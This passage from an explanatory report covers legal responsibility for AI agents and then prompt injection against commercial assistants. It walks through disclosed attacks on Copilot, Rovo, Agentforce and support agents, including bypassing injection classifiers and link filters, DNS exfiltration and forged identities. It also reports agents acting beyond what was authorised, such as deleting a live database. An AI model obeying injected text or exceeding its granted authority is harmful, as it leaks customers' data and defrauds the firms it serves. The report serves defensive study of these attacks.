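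Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), takes a similar view of responsibility. *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (Bolt, 2026) reports that, at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, he objected to describing AI agents as having wills of their own. "The man who wielded the hammer ought to suffer the consequences of his conduct," he said. He also said that where companies had described an agent as breaking loose, the audit trails showed that it had followed instructions.

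Ferguson's argument is too simple for a case like PocketOS, where nobody had told the coding agent to delete the live database. Brinsa (2026) raises this case in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* and answers that the agent never went beyond the access it had. That is a good reason to hold people responsible, but it differs from Ferguson's because it rests on people having given the agent that access, even if they did not order the deletion. Brinsa also stresses that the chairman's remarks are not law, since no rule, statute or court decision backs them.

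Ferguson sees no need for new laws yet. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that the FTC has meanwhile opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR over their agents and security tests. He expects companies to need detailed logs of who authorised a task, and with what permissions and limits, to satisfy the agency.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that the main US anti-hacking statute is poorly suited to AI agents because it requires a person to access a computer intentionally. Someone whose agent breaks into a system while doing another job may not have intended it to do so. Vogel (2026) notes in *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?* that Senators Hawley and Murphy have proposed extending the statute to developers and operators whose agents recklessly cause damage.

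Other rules give customers information or access to a person. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of AI systems meant to interact directly with people to ensure that those people are told they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The provider is broadly the firm that develops the system or sells it under its own name, so a shop that buys a chatbot depends on its vendor to build in the notice.

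A California statute on customers' access to human agents takes effect on 1 January 2027 (PYMNTS, *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs*, 2026). Its text (CalMatters, *AB 1609*, 2026) covers businesses with more than $500 million in annual US revenue. When a Californian customer asks for a person during business hours, the business must make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes or to set an appointment within one business day. It may not pass its chatbot off as human, as Cursor's support bot "Sam" appeared to be. Penalties run up to $5,000 for an initial violation and $10,000 for each later one. Only public prosecutors, not customers, can enforce the law.

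The right to a human agent will help customers who already doubt an answer. Someone convinced by the answer has no reason to ask for an agent, and may not raise the right point even when talking to one. Moffatt phoned an Air Canada employee on the day of the first booking to ask how large the discount was. There is no evidence that the employee mentioned the rule against claiming it after travel.

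### Whether a disclaimer protects the company

Companies often put a warning such as "AI can make mistakes" beside the chat window. Defenders of this practice argue that the warning is honest, that no company can guarantee a language model's output, and that customers who have read the warning can check anything important. Song and Wang report that the Hangzhou court found the developer had taken reasonable care, partly because it used common technical measures to improve accuracy and partly because it reminded users that the content might be wrong.

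The usual reply is that a company cannot save wages by inviting customers to ask a chatbot instead of staff, then blame those customers for believing the answers. Rivers's reasoning supports this. Air Canada had linked its chatbot's reply to the correct rule, which is more useful than a general warning, but he still saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

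Rivers did not rule on the effect of a disclaimer, however. Air Canada referred to terms in its tariff, which sets out its conditions for carrying passengers, but never produced the relevant part, so he held that it had not proved a contractual defence. One of the academics in the email exchange wondered whether such terms would be enforceable against a consumer at all, which the decision does not settle.

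A specific notice should protect an organisation better than a general one, because a customer who reads "AI can make mistakes" can't tell which answer to doubt. If the furniture retailer's chat window states that only staff can approve refunds above £200, a customer can no longer reasonably believe that the bot has authority to promise a £500 refund. But a notice in a chat window doesn't protect against claims from people who never saw it, such as the neighbour whose address the bot gave away or the company that an AI summary defamed.

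### Deploying firm, vendor and model maker

A business chatbot usually involves at least three companies. One trains the model, a software vendor builds a product around it, and the deploying firm offers that product to customers. After a failure, the deploying firm can argue that it bought the product in good faith and cannot inspect or repair the model.

This is unconvincing from the customer's side. Moffatt had no contract with whoever built Air Canada's chatbot and probably couldn't have found out who that was. The deploying firm chose the product, connected it to customer records and decided what it could do unsupervised. The firm can pay the customer first and then claim against its suppliers. California's statute is compatible with this, because a defendant may still present evidence of another company's fault.

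A company's claim against its suppliers may fail in practice. Vogel, who heads the non-profit EqualAI, describes a crisis simulation it ran for executives in which the mock company's vendor contracts did not cover who is responsible when an AI agent makes a mistake. Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* advises companies to check their vendors and to allocate responsibility in the contract. A large bank can insist on such a clause, but a small shop that accepts a vendor's standard terms usually can't, and may have to absorb the loss itself.

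Vendors argue that they supply a configurable tool and that the customer chose the settings. That is fair if a retailer raised its agent's refund limit from £200 to £2,000, but less fair if the fault was in the vendor's own defaults. In an example from Brinsa, an employee asks an agent only to draft a reply to a complaint. The company has connected the agent to customer records and outgoing email, and the application's developer has set it to send without confirmation. If the agent then sends out private data, the employee, the company and the developer have all contributed to the disclosure.

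Model makers have a stronger argument, because a general-purpose model has thousands of uses that its maker never sees. Ferguson accepted a version of this argument in 2024 when, as an FTC commissioner, he dissented from the agency's action against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. In his view, a provider should be liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the recipient will use the product to break the law. The FTC set the order aside in December 2025. The argument is much weaker when the company that runs the model also publishes its output, as the Munich search engine did.

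The fairest arrangement is probably for the deploying firm to answer to the customer and for the companies involved to divide the cost according to who controlled the part that failed. Dividing the cost this way requires records of who set each permission, but Vogel reports that the audit trails in EqualAI's exercise were not detailed enough to reconstruct what the agent had done.

### Contracts with partners

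Dealings between businesses follow somewhat different rules. Much consumer protection law does not apply, and California's right to a human agent does not cover business-to-business lines. Courts are also more willing to hold companies to the terms they negotiated. Partners can therefore agree in advance which orders an AI agent may place, up to what value, how long either side has to cancel, and who bears the cost of a mistake.

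Such terms also limit apparent authority. If a retailer's contract with its supplier requires a named buyer to confirm any order above £10,000, the supplier cannot reasonably rely on an unconfirmed £24,000 order for chairs. Without that clause, the supplier has a strong case for enforcing the order, particularly if the retailer has accepted and paid for every automated order for the past two years.

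A confidentiality agreement with a partner can impose a stricter duty than negligence law imposes towards consumers. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada was careless, but a company that has promised to keep a partner's prices secret usually breaks the contract by disclosing them, however carefully it chose and tested its software. If the start-up that wrote to Zoho had signed such an agreement with the rival bidder, blaming its AI agent would have been a weak defence.

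When software acts for both sides of a deal, it is hard to establish what either party knew. In 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled on trades that automated programs had made at about 250 times the market rate on the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine. Quoine had reversed the trades, and the trading firm B2C2 had sued. Because the programs were deterministic, the majority looked at what B2C2's programmer had known and intended when writing the code. It found that the programmer had not known of a mistake, and Quoine lost. A court could not easily do the same with two language models negotiating a price, because no programmer decides in advance how a model will respond to a particular offer.

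## Why text that a model reads can redirect it

Chris Bakke got a car dealer's chatbot to agree to sell him a Tahoe for one dollar by typing instructions into the chat window. He needed no password or technical skill. This technique, called prompt injection, works because a language model receives its owner's instructions and everyone else's words in the same form. The furniture retailer's support agent is vulnerable in the same way whenever it reads an email.

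### One email, step by step

When the customer with the cracked oak table writes in, the agent handles her email like this:

1. The software joins the company's instructions, the tool descriptions and her email into a single sequence of tokens.
2. The model continues the sequence. What it adds may be a reply or a tool call, such as a request to look up her order.
3. After a tool call, the software adds the result, here the order record with its delivery notes, and the model repeats step 2 on the longer sequence.
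4. Once the model produces a reply with no tool call, the mail system sends it.

Text written by outsiders enters at steps 1 and 3. It can act as an instruction at step 2, because the model calculates each new token from the whole sequence, and nothing forces that calculation to prioritise the company's text.

He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, write this step as Aₜ ~ π(· | Hₜ), where Aₜ is the agent's next action, π is the model, and Hₜ is the history so far: the task, the earlier actions and everything the tools have returned. The model draws its next action at random, with probabilities that depend on the history. An attacker who writes an email or delivery note that the agent reads controls part of Hₜ, and can therefore shift those probabilities without access to the model or the company's instructions.

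An AI agent that serves customers has to be influenced by what they write. A description of a cracked furniture leg, for example, should make a refund more likely. But text telling the agent what to do next can also make it more likely to call other tools, such as one that looks up a stranger's order. He et al. distinguish attacks that add a tool call the task never needed from attacks that change the details of a necessary call, such as the wording of a reply. The second kind is generally harder to defend against, because the company can't switch off a tool that the task requires.

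### How the idea developed

On 11 September 2022 Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, was asked to translate text into French. The text contained an order to produce a silly phrase instead, and GPT-3 obeyed it even when the request warned that the text might contain tricks. The next day Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, named the problem after SQL injection, an older attack on databases.

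Four days after coining the name "prompt injection", Willison (2022) wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection". He hoped that developers would one day be able to pass instructions and data to a model separately, but it turned out that one OpenAI model already accepted them separately and was still vulnerable. By April 2023 he thought a clean separation was extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the existing design of language models.

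In these early examples the attacker typed directly into the model. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker could instead leave text where someone else's model would find it, such as on a web page or in an email. The paper demonstrated this on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page a user had open in the browser and followed instructions there that the user couldn't see.

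Greshake and colleagues compared a model reading untrusted text to a computer running an unknown program. They described attacks ranging from data theft and fraud to false summaries of other people's emails. An email assistant could spread an attack because it both reads and sends messages.

### The National Cyber Security Centre's argument

In a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C argues that developers can reduce the risk of prompt injection but may never remove it. Developers solved SQL injection by separating commands from data, but a language model has no such separation inside it. They should therefore design systems to limit what a successful attack can do.

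The history of SQL injection supports him. SQL is the language websites use to send commands to databases. If a site builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor types in the name box, the visitor can type a piece of SQL and the database will run it. With a parameterised query, the developer sends a command with a gap in it and supplies the name separately, so the database treats the name only as a value, whatever characters it contains. But the fix helps only where developers use it. According to David C, attacks peaked around 2010, and it took a decade of breaches before they became rare.

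Developers label each part of a prompt as coming from the system, the user, the model itself or a tool, so the claim that a model has no separation inside it needs qualifying. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls these labels useful but says they do not create a hard security boundary.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined the internal activity of four models to find out why text can redirect them. They put identical web text inside each label in turn and trained a simple classifier to recognise the label from the model's internal activity. They then gave the models text from real users, deliberately mislabelled as tool output. The classifier put the probability that this was user text at 76% to 88% on average, and that it was tool output at no more than 20%. The models apparently relied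 more on the style of the text than on its label, so a command on a web page can register as the user's own. Ye and colleagues also attempted 1,000 data thefts on an agent, which succeeded far more often when the planted command registered as the user's. They have not tested the classifiers on larger models.

Researchers can also change the model's design. In a standard model, the word "refund" becomes the same list of numbers whether it comes from the company's policy or from a stranger's email. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) applies a fixed rotation to the numbers whenever a word belongs to data, and an outsider can't forge or remove this mark by typing something. The success rate of attacks fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark and from 45% to 36% on another. These were small models with no special training against attacks, so a larger effort might do better. But the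 mark is only one more input to the model's calculation, so the model may still follow instructions in text marked as data.

In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) argue that perfect protection is impossible as long as trusted and untrusted text pass through the same calculation. As part of their proof, they consider an ideal detector that guesses from the numbers inside a model which kind of text produced them. If both kinds are equally common, the detector's lowest possible error rate is ½(1 − TV). TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two kinds of text produce identical distributions of numbers and 1 when the distributions never overlap. A TV of 0.98 would give a minimum error rate of 1%.

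The formula is standard, and the overlap is obvious for single words, which start with the same numbers whoever wrote them. Pant and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that there is an overlap deeper in the model too, where the numbers also reflect the surrounding text. Their result also rules out only perfect protection, so it is consistent with an attack that works once in a billion attempts, which no shop would worry about. David C's premise is right about the models that companies use today, but nobody has shown that it must hold for every future design, and he himself says only that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated".

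### Whether a lower rate is enough

Training can narrow the gap. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compared the models of its day to a computer on which every program runs with full system privileges, and proposed training models to rank instructions by source. In the version used in *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), system messages rank highest, followed by developer messages, user messages and tool output. The rule applies instructions in that order, each narrowing the set of allowed replies, and skips any instruction that would leave no allowed reply. If the retailer's instructions forbid promising more than £200 and an email demands a promise of £500, the model should disregard the demand.

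Guo and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini on such conflicts while a second model kept generating new ones. GPT-5-Mini's resistance to human attackers who adapted their attempts rose from 63.8% to 88.2%.

Ranking instructions by source is an awkward fit for customer service. If the retailer's software labels an email as user text, a stranger's instructions rank just below the developer's. If it labels the email as tool output, the model should not follow any instructions in it, yet the company wants the agent to act on a customer's request for a refund. Unlike a database, which never has to treat a name typed into a form as an instruction, a support agent has to act on some of what outsiders ask, and the hard part is deciding which requests the sender is entitled to make.

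Many security specialists object that lowering an attack's success rate does not create a security boundary. A parameterised query separates instructions from data for every input, so an attacker gains nothing by searching for one that gets through. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that when the separation is only probabilistic, an attacker can use an optimiser, a program that keeps varying an attack until one version succeeds. The attacker may then be able to reuse that version on every shop with the same model.

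Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, says that catching 95% of attacks is "very much a failing grade" in web security. Willison's newsletter *New prompt injection papers* (2025) describes a study in which adaptive attackers got past 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. OpenAI has written that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

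How much the success rate matters depends on how much harm one successful attack could do. The retailer presumably already loses some refunds to people who lie to its staff, and an agent that paid out wrongly once in a thousand emails might be no worse. If one success could expose the whole customer database, once in a thousand would be far too often. A lower rate gives the company more time to detect an attack, because attackers usually have to refine their attempts. David C advises companies to watch for failed tool calls as an early sign.

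### Separation outside the model

Ordinary software around the model can restore some of the separation that the model lacks. The retailer's £200 refund limit works this way if the payment software enforces it. Pant and colleagues explicitly exclude such external checks from their impossibility result. More ambitious designs settle the agent's plan before the agent reads any outside text. Willison welcomed one of them, Google DeepMind's CaMeL, as a break from two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress". However, a study by He and colleagues found that CaMeL left agents noticeably less able to complete their tasks.

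However, separating commands from data does not protect an agent from lies. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) warns that hostile data can corrupt the details of a tool call even when the agent follows no outside instruction. For example, a buyer who falsely reports a cracked leg gives the agent no orders but may still get £180.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble the tricks that fraudsters play on people. To stop them, a filter would have to detect a lie, often without the necessary context. OpenAI expects a sufficiently intelligent model to resist such tricks better than a person would, but still recommends putting the same controls on an AI agent that a company would put on a human employee in the same job, such as a cap on refunds.

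This supports David C's design advice whether or not his premise about how models work internally is correct. Even an agent that separated commands from data perfectly would need limits, because it would still deal with dishonest customers. He adds that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use of a language model.

### The confused deputy

David C suggests that developers treat the model as a confused deputy instead of thinking of prompt injection as a kind of code injection. The classic example comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

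Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can execute, and name a file where it would save debugging information. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. One customer named the billing file as the place for his debugging information. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and let it write, and the billing records were lost.

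Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the customer and the company, with no way to specify which it was using, rather than to the code or the permission alone. Programming the compiler to reject the billing file by name would have left every other sensitive file exposed. Hardy's solution was a capability, a single reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for his own output file, but could not give it one for the billing file because he would not have one.

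The retailer's agent is in the same position as the compiler. When a stranger emails somebody else's order number, the lookup tool checks the agent's permission to see the order, not the stranger's, and the agent has permission. In a survey of 116 papers, Chu traces every attack on agents' tools to the same root cause, trust in the wrong party.

The compiler could be fixed because its programmers could find the line of code that saved debugging information and attach the customer's permission to it. A language model has no such line, because it produces every tool call in one calculation from the company's words and the stranger's together. A developer therefore cannot mark in advance which calls the model will make on whose behalf. This is why David C calls models "inherently confusable".

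Software outside the model can still determine whose authority applies. David C recommends a rule from an exchange on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from someone, it should have only that person's privileges. An agent reading a customer's email could then look up her orders but not other customers' orders. Strictly applied, the rule would also prevent the agent from issuing refunds, since customers can't refund themselves. It could file a refund request, as she could on the website, for an employee or separate software to approve or reject. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* reports an acknowledgement that this approach would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

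### The three conditions for data theft

Willison offers a less restrictive test for the danger of data theft. An attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, reads text the attacker can influence, and can send information out. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta".

The retailer's agent meets all three conditions: it can read order records, it takes messages from a public inbox and it replies by email. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* gives an example of such a theft, in which an attacker tricks a lookup agent into sending raw customer records instead of a summary. Removing any one of the three conditions blocks the theft.

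Limiting the lookup tool to the verified customer's own orders would restrict the private data the agent can retrieve. This works as long as that customer wrote all the outside text in the prompt. If the agent also opens a courier's tracking page, the prompt will contain a third party's text as well as the customer's address, and the retailer will need another safeguard.

To keep untrusted text from the model, the shop would have to replace the inbox with a form that accepts only an order number and one of five complaints, and strip the delivery notes from its records. The model would then not receive the description of the cracked leg, and the shop would have little need for a language model.

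Blocking the routes by which data can leave is more practical. The agent could draft replies for an employee to check and send, or the mail software could send each reply only to the address on the order that the agent looked up, so that stolen details would go to the person they belong to. But the retailer has to find every route, including, as Willison points out, web requests that only load an image and links that somebody clicks.

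Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns his test for data theft into a design rule and widens it. An unsupervised agent may have at most two of these three properties in one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change something or communicate externally. The third property covers changes such as refunds and cancelled orders, which his test leaves out.

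Willison welcomed the addition but objected that untrusted input combined with the ability to change things can do harm even without private data. If the retailer removed its agent's order lookup but kept the inbox and the refund tool, a persuasive email could still get a £180 refund for an undamaged table. Meta could answer that a refund tool counts as a sensitive system, so the agent would have all three properties and a person would have to approve its refunds.

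Even an agent with no private data and no tools can make a false promise, such as telling a customer that she has a year to return a sofa. Meta lists misinformation in replies among the problems its rule does not solve. The customer's email may have steered the agent towards that answer, or the model may have made up a policy, as Cursor's support bot did.

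## Flaws that researchers found in commercial AI assistants

If any text a model reads can redirect it, assistants connected to company mailboxes and customer records should be open to attack. Security researchers have tested this on products from Microsoft, Salesforce, Atlassian, OpenAI and others, and in 2025 and 2026 they repeatedly extracted private data.

### How these findings become public

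Researchers usually attack a live product through test accounts, or build a copy of a company's system and attack that. They then report the flaw privately to the vendor, wait for a patch and publish their findings. Many vendors pay a reward, called a bug bounty, for valid reports. A serious flaw may also receive a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

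A successful attack shows that a real product had the flaw, and the evidence is stronger when the vendor issues a patch or pays for the report. It doesn't indicate how often criminals use the flaw or how many other products share it. Researchers describe the attack that worked and rarely say how many others failed.

Many of the researchers who report these flaws work for companies that sell protection against such attacks. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) expresses an instinctive suspicion of security researchers' reports because so many are overhyped.

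Payment also affects which flaws become public. In July 2026 GitHub cut its public bounties by at least half, citing a large number of poor reports written with AI. Bishop Fox's *Rogue Agents, Bounty Cuts & the AI Brake Pedal* (2026) warns that someone who finds a serious flaw may now prefer to sell it to a broker, who might pay two or three times as much. If researchers publish fewer flaws in future, products won't necessarily be safer.

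### Strangers' text beside private data

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails, chats and files. In January 2025 Aim Labs, a security research group, told Microsoft about a flaw it called EchoLeak, through which an outsider could steal data from Copilot by sending an employee a single email. The email contained instructions meant for the model. When the employee later asked a question, Copilot could retrieve the email and add it to the prompt along with private documents. The instructions then led Copilot to send private data to the attacker's server inside a web address.

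Researchers call this a zero-click attack, because the employee doesn't have to open the email or click on anything in it. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral) describes how it got past two defences Microsoft already had against such attacks: a classifier that looks for injected instructions and a filter that removes links.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Microsoft finished patching EchoLeak in May 2025. Microsoft said no attacker had obtained sensitive user data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*. Willison (2025) described EchoLeak as an extended version of an attack already seen in a dozen products.

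After the patch closed one route, researchers found others. eSecurity Planet's *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* covers a June 2026 flaw that Microsoft has also patched. The assistant itself could not reach the internet in that case, but Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) explains that data still escaped through trusted services and the behaviour of the user's browser.

In December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presented three more zero-click attacks on Copilot, found at the security company Cato Networks. Like EchoLeak, all three began with an email. The data left through an image address, a link to a saved file or a piece of code. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), Microsoft's documentation described a block on outbound traffic from the protected area where code runs, but the block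 failed. Microsoft patched the three routes between 17 September and 15 November, and Cato knew of no use of them in real attacks.

Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, reports that the team that found ReLeak had also found EchoLeak, and quotes the team as saying that "too little progress has been made". The team has an interest in saying so, but the repeated findings support the claim. Copilot's purpose is to read an employee's email alongside the company's documents, so Microsoft can't easily remove the cause of these flaws, but it can block the routes by which data can leak as researchers find them.

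### Why switching off web search did not protect Rovo

Atlassian's assistant, Rovo, can search two of the company's products: Jira, which companies use to track tasks, and Confluence, which stores shared documents. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, published on 5 August 2026, describes a test in which a user uploaded a document with hidden instructions and asked Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Rovo searched for the tickets, then added the contents of tickets and Confluence pages to a web address on the attacker's site and opened that address without asking the user for approval.

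Rovo's tool for opening web pages did not check whether Rovo had composed the address itself. A user who returned to the conversation later would have seen sensible suggestions for the tickets and no trace of the theft. Victims may therefore not know they were attacked, which is one reason to be cautious when a vendor or researcher knows of no real attacks.

The attack also worked when the organisation had switched off web search. According to PromptArmor, the setting left in place the tool that opens search results. The assistant could therefore still send a request to an outside address, which is what the attacker needed, though an administrator might well assume that switching off web search had prevented this. Switching off one feature may not remove an ability, because another feature may provide it too. For example, if the furniture retailer stopped its agent from issuing refunds but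 still let it issue gift cards, the agent could still give away the company's money.

Rovo had other features that could send such requests. It displayed images whose addresses appeared in its answers, which required contacting the servers that held them. PromptArmor did not demonstrate a full attack on Rovo this way. Varonis, a data security company, found that Rovo also had a research agent that could browse websites over several steps.

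Varonis's own attack, RovoBlast, started from a link that opened Rovo with a prompt already written. One click by a logged-in employee ran the prompt with that employee's permissions. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attack extracted a private API key from Confluence, and that Atlassian fixed the flaw on its own servers on 8 July and paid $6,000 for the report. The fix closed the route through the link, but neither security company established whether it also affected instructions hidden in files.

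PromptArmor had told Atlassian about the hidden instructions on 23 May. Atlassian thanked it and assigned a case number, but had not answered its later messages by the time PromptArmor published its findings. As of 8 August, The Hacker News could not confirm that Atlassian had fixed the flaw. It also noted that the finding about the web search setting came only from PromptArmor, and it disputed PromptArmor's description of the attack as zero-click, since the victim had to give Rovo the poisoned file and make a request. PromptArmor's test is a counterexample to a post on Atlassian's community site, *Can Rovo Be Tricked by Malicious Files?*, which answers "No" and explains that Rovo filters and scans files before the model uses them.

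In both attacks, Rovo could reveal only what the employee using it was allowed to see, though that may include Slack, Microsoft 365 and Google documents as well as Atlassian's own products. Varonis advises companies to disconnect services they don't need and to prevent Rovo from accessing legal, personnel and financial records. But on a site with several apps from the Jira family, blocking Rovo in one app leaves its search and chat available if any of the others has it enabled.

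### Public forms and inboxes that feed an agent

An attacker targeting Copilot or Rovo has to get text to a particular employee. An AI customer-service agent is easier to reach because it is designed to read messages from strangers.

Microsoft showcased a customer-service agent that the consultancy McKinsey built with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's platform for building agents. Zenity, which sells security software for AI agents, made a copy of the agent and attacked the copy. Sharbat (2025), in *A Copilot Studio Story 2*, explains that the agent read every email arriving in its inbox, looked up the customer's details and forwarded the request to the right employee. Zenity first got it to reveal the names of its files and tools, then used further emails to make it send the contents of an internal file and dozens of customer records to an outside address.

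No real customer data leaked. Mitchell (2025), in *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records*, notes that Zenity had connected its copy to a test version of Salesforce, the customer database. McKinsey's own agent may have had safeguards that the copy lacked, although Sharbat says that it also responded to any email. The test shows what Microsoft's platform allowed. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, issued a fix in April 2025, about two months after Zenity's report, and paid $8,000.

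Microsoft did not explain the fix, but Zenity's tests suggested that it mainly filtered out malicious prompts. Sharbat expects attacks with different wording to get through, which is plausible given how easily adaptive attackers have beaten published defences. Once an attack gets past the filter, the agent can still query the customer database and choose who receives the answer.

*Pwn the Enterprise*, a newsletter about Zenity's 2025 conference talk, says that the team found more than 3,500 Copilot Studio agents on the internet. Mitchell reports Zenity's warning that all of these remained "wide open" to similar attacks, but the newsletter does not indicate that Zenity tested whether it could break into all of them.

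Tenable, another security company, built its own travel agent on the same platform. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes how simple prompt injections made the agent reveal payment card data and book a trip for $0. Tenable chose the agent's permissions itself, so the test is better evidence of the mistakes a careless builder could make than of mistakes Microsoft's customers had made. It also shows that an attacker can take money as well as data if an agent can change prices.

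Attackers can also reach agents through public web forms. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) reports that the security company Capsule published such attacks on Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce in April 2026. An outsider typed instructions into a form, and an agent later read the entry as part of its work and sent private data out. According to VentureBeat's report, safety checks in Copilot Studio flagged the request, but the agent still sent the data.

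Microsoft had already patched the Copilot Studio flaw and given it a CVE number (Microsoft, *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, 2026). Salesforce didn't give the Agentforce flaw a CVE number but, according to Claw Times, said it had fixed the specific scenario Capsule described.

Capsule's attack on Agentforce was one of three in about a year that used a public form for sales enquiries. The text that potential customers type into the form goes straight into the company's customer records. The security company Noma found the earliest attack, ForcedLeak, which used the form's description box and sent data to a Salesforce-related address (The Hacker News, 2025). Salesforce patched the flaw in September 2025.

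A year later Zenity published SalesBleed. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) explains that Salesforce had a control that removed untrusted links from an agent's output. Zenity got round it by hiding data in DNS requests, which computers send to find a website's numerical address. The agent leaked company names and deal sizes, and Zenity says it could have leaked anything its query tool could reach. Salesforce closed this gap on 18 August 2026. As with Copilot, the vendor blocked the route by which data left, but the agent still read strangers' text while it had access to customer records.

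Some attacks cause data to leak only later. In an earlier test on Einstein, another Salesforce assistant, Zenity's team planted instructions through a public support form. When a sales employee later asked about open cases, Einstein changed the email addresses of the company's customer contacts to one the attacker controlled. Any email the company then sent to those customers would have gone to the attacker, and nobody checking Einstein's own outgoing messages would have noticed. Salesforce said its engineers were working on a fix, gave no date and closed the case.

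The same newsletter describes an attack on Google's Gemini in which an employee asked for a supplier's bank details and received the attacker's instead. The employee would then pay the attacker, believing the money was going to the supplier.

Demonstrations can end up in statistics about harm. In the OECD's database of AI incidents, the entry on Capsule's findings, *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks*, includes an AI-generated explanation that classes them as "realized harm". But the accounts of Capsule's work describe a company testing products, and none names a victim.

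### Weak identity checks

*Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) describes tests of how well AI support agents establish who is asking, which they must do before revealing an order or changing an account. De Ceukelaire, a founding member of the bug bounty company Intigriti, presented the tests at DEF CON 34, a hacking conference. The work earned more than $50,000 in bounties over a few weekends and used no automated scanning tools.

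Some agents treated the sender's address on an email as proof of identity, although senders can forge it. If the agent also let an outsider receive a copy of the reply, an attacker could read another customer's private details. In other cases the company checked the address, but its mail system and its agent interpreted the same message differently, so the mail system verified the attacker's own address and the agent then looked up the victim's account.

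Companies also checked identity less strictly on some channels than on others. One chat agent limited guesses at a security code, but a caller to an automated phone line might be able to start guessing again. Some phone systems trusted caller ID, which callers can fake. Others asked for facts that an attacker could guess. In one case, testers took over an account by trying combinations for the last four digits of a US social security number.

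Unlike prompt injection, these failures can happen when an agent correctly follows its instructions for the presumed customer, so training it to resist injected instructions would not help. The company has to ensure that the identity it verifies, the account it opens and the address it replies to all belong to the same person, and ordinary software can enforce this.

An agent must also be able to identify who wrote the documents it relies on. The testers wrote an email that appeared to contain an earlier message from the support team, and the agent treated that message as approval for a $4,200 refund. In another test, they posted an invented promotional code in a comment on a company's forum. The system that gathered the company's web pages for its agent did not separate customers' comments from official policy, so the agent could offer the code to other customers and cite the company's website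 as its source.

An employee reviewing the agent's answer might not catch the false promotion, since the citation would look like any other internal document. The testers also found that some emails can show one text to a person and another to an agent. The employee's approval then offers little protection, because the employee and the agent are judging different messages.

The bounties suggest that companies accepted many of these findings as genuine, but Ayoub and De Ceukelaire say little about repairs. Chrome's vulnerability programme marked one report "Won't Fix". It concerned the AI assistant in Google's Chrome browser, which could leak a one-time login code while helping a user reply to an email. The article doesn't say how many agents passed the tests, so the $50,000 doesn't measure how many fail.

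### Powers wider than the requester's

An agent may correctly identify someone and still do more for that person than it should. In *Confused Deputies in Slack*, Beede reports on a month of attacks on two agents that employees used through Slack, one for IT and security questions and the other for software development. Companies connect such assistants to email, Jira, GitHub and Zoom.

The agents acted through service accounts, which belong to software rather than a person. These accounts had wider permissions than the employee making the request, so the agents were confused deputies, like Hardy's compiler.

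In conversations with several participants, one agent also revealed other employees' Gmail and Zoom data. GitHub remained accessible after someone had explicitly disconnected it. Beede also got an agent to post a phishing message, one that imitates a genuine message to trick readers, in a channel that reached all staff.

Beede works for Life360, which makes a family-safety app, so there is less reason to suspect that this study was meant to promote a security product. However, it covers only two agents, and the abstract mentions no fixes. The leaks it describes went to colleagues, but some companies share Slack channels with clients and suppliers, where the same flaw would send private data outside the company.

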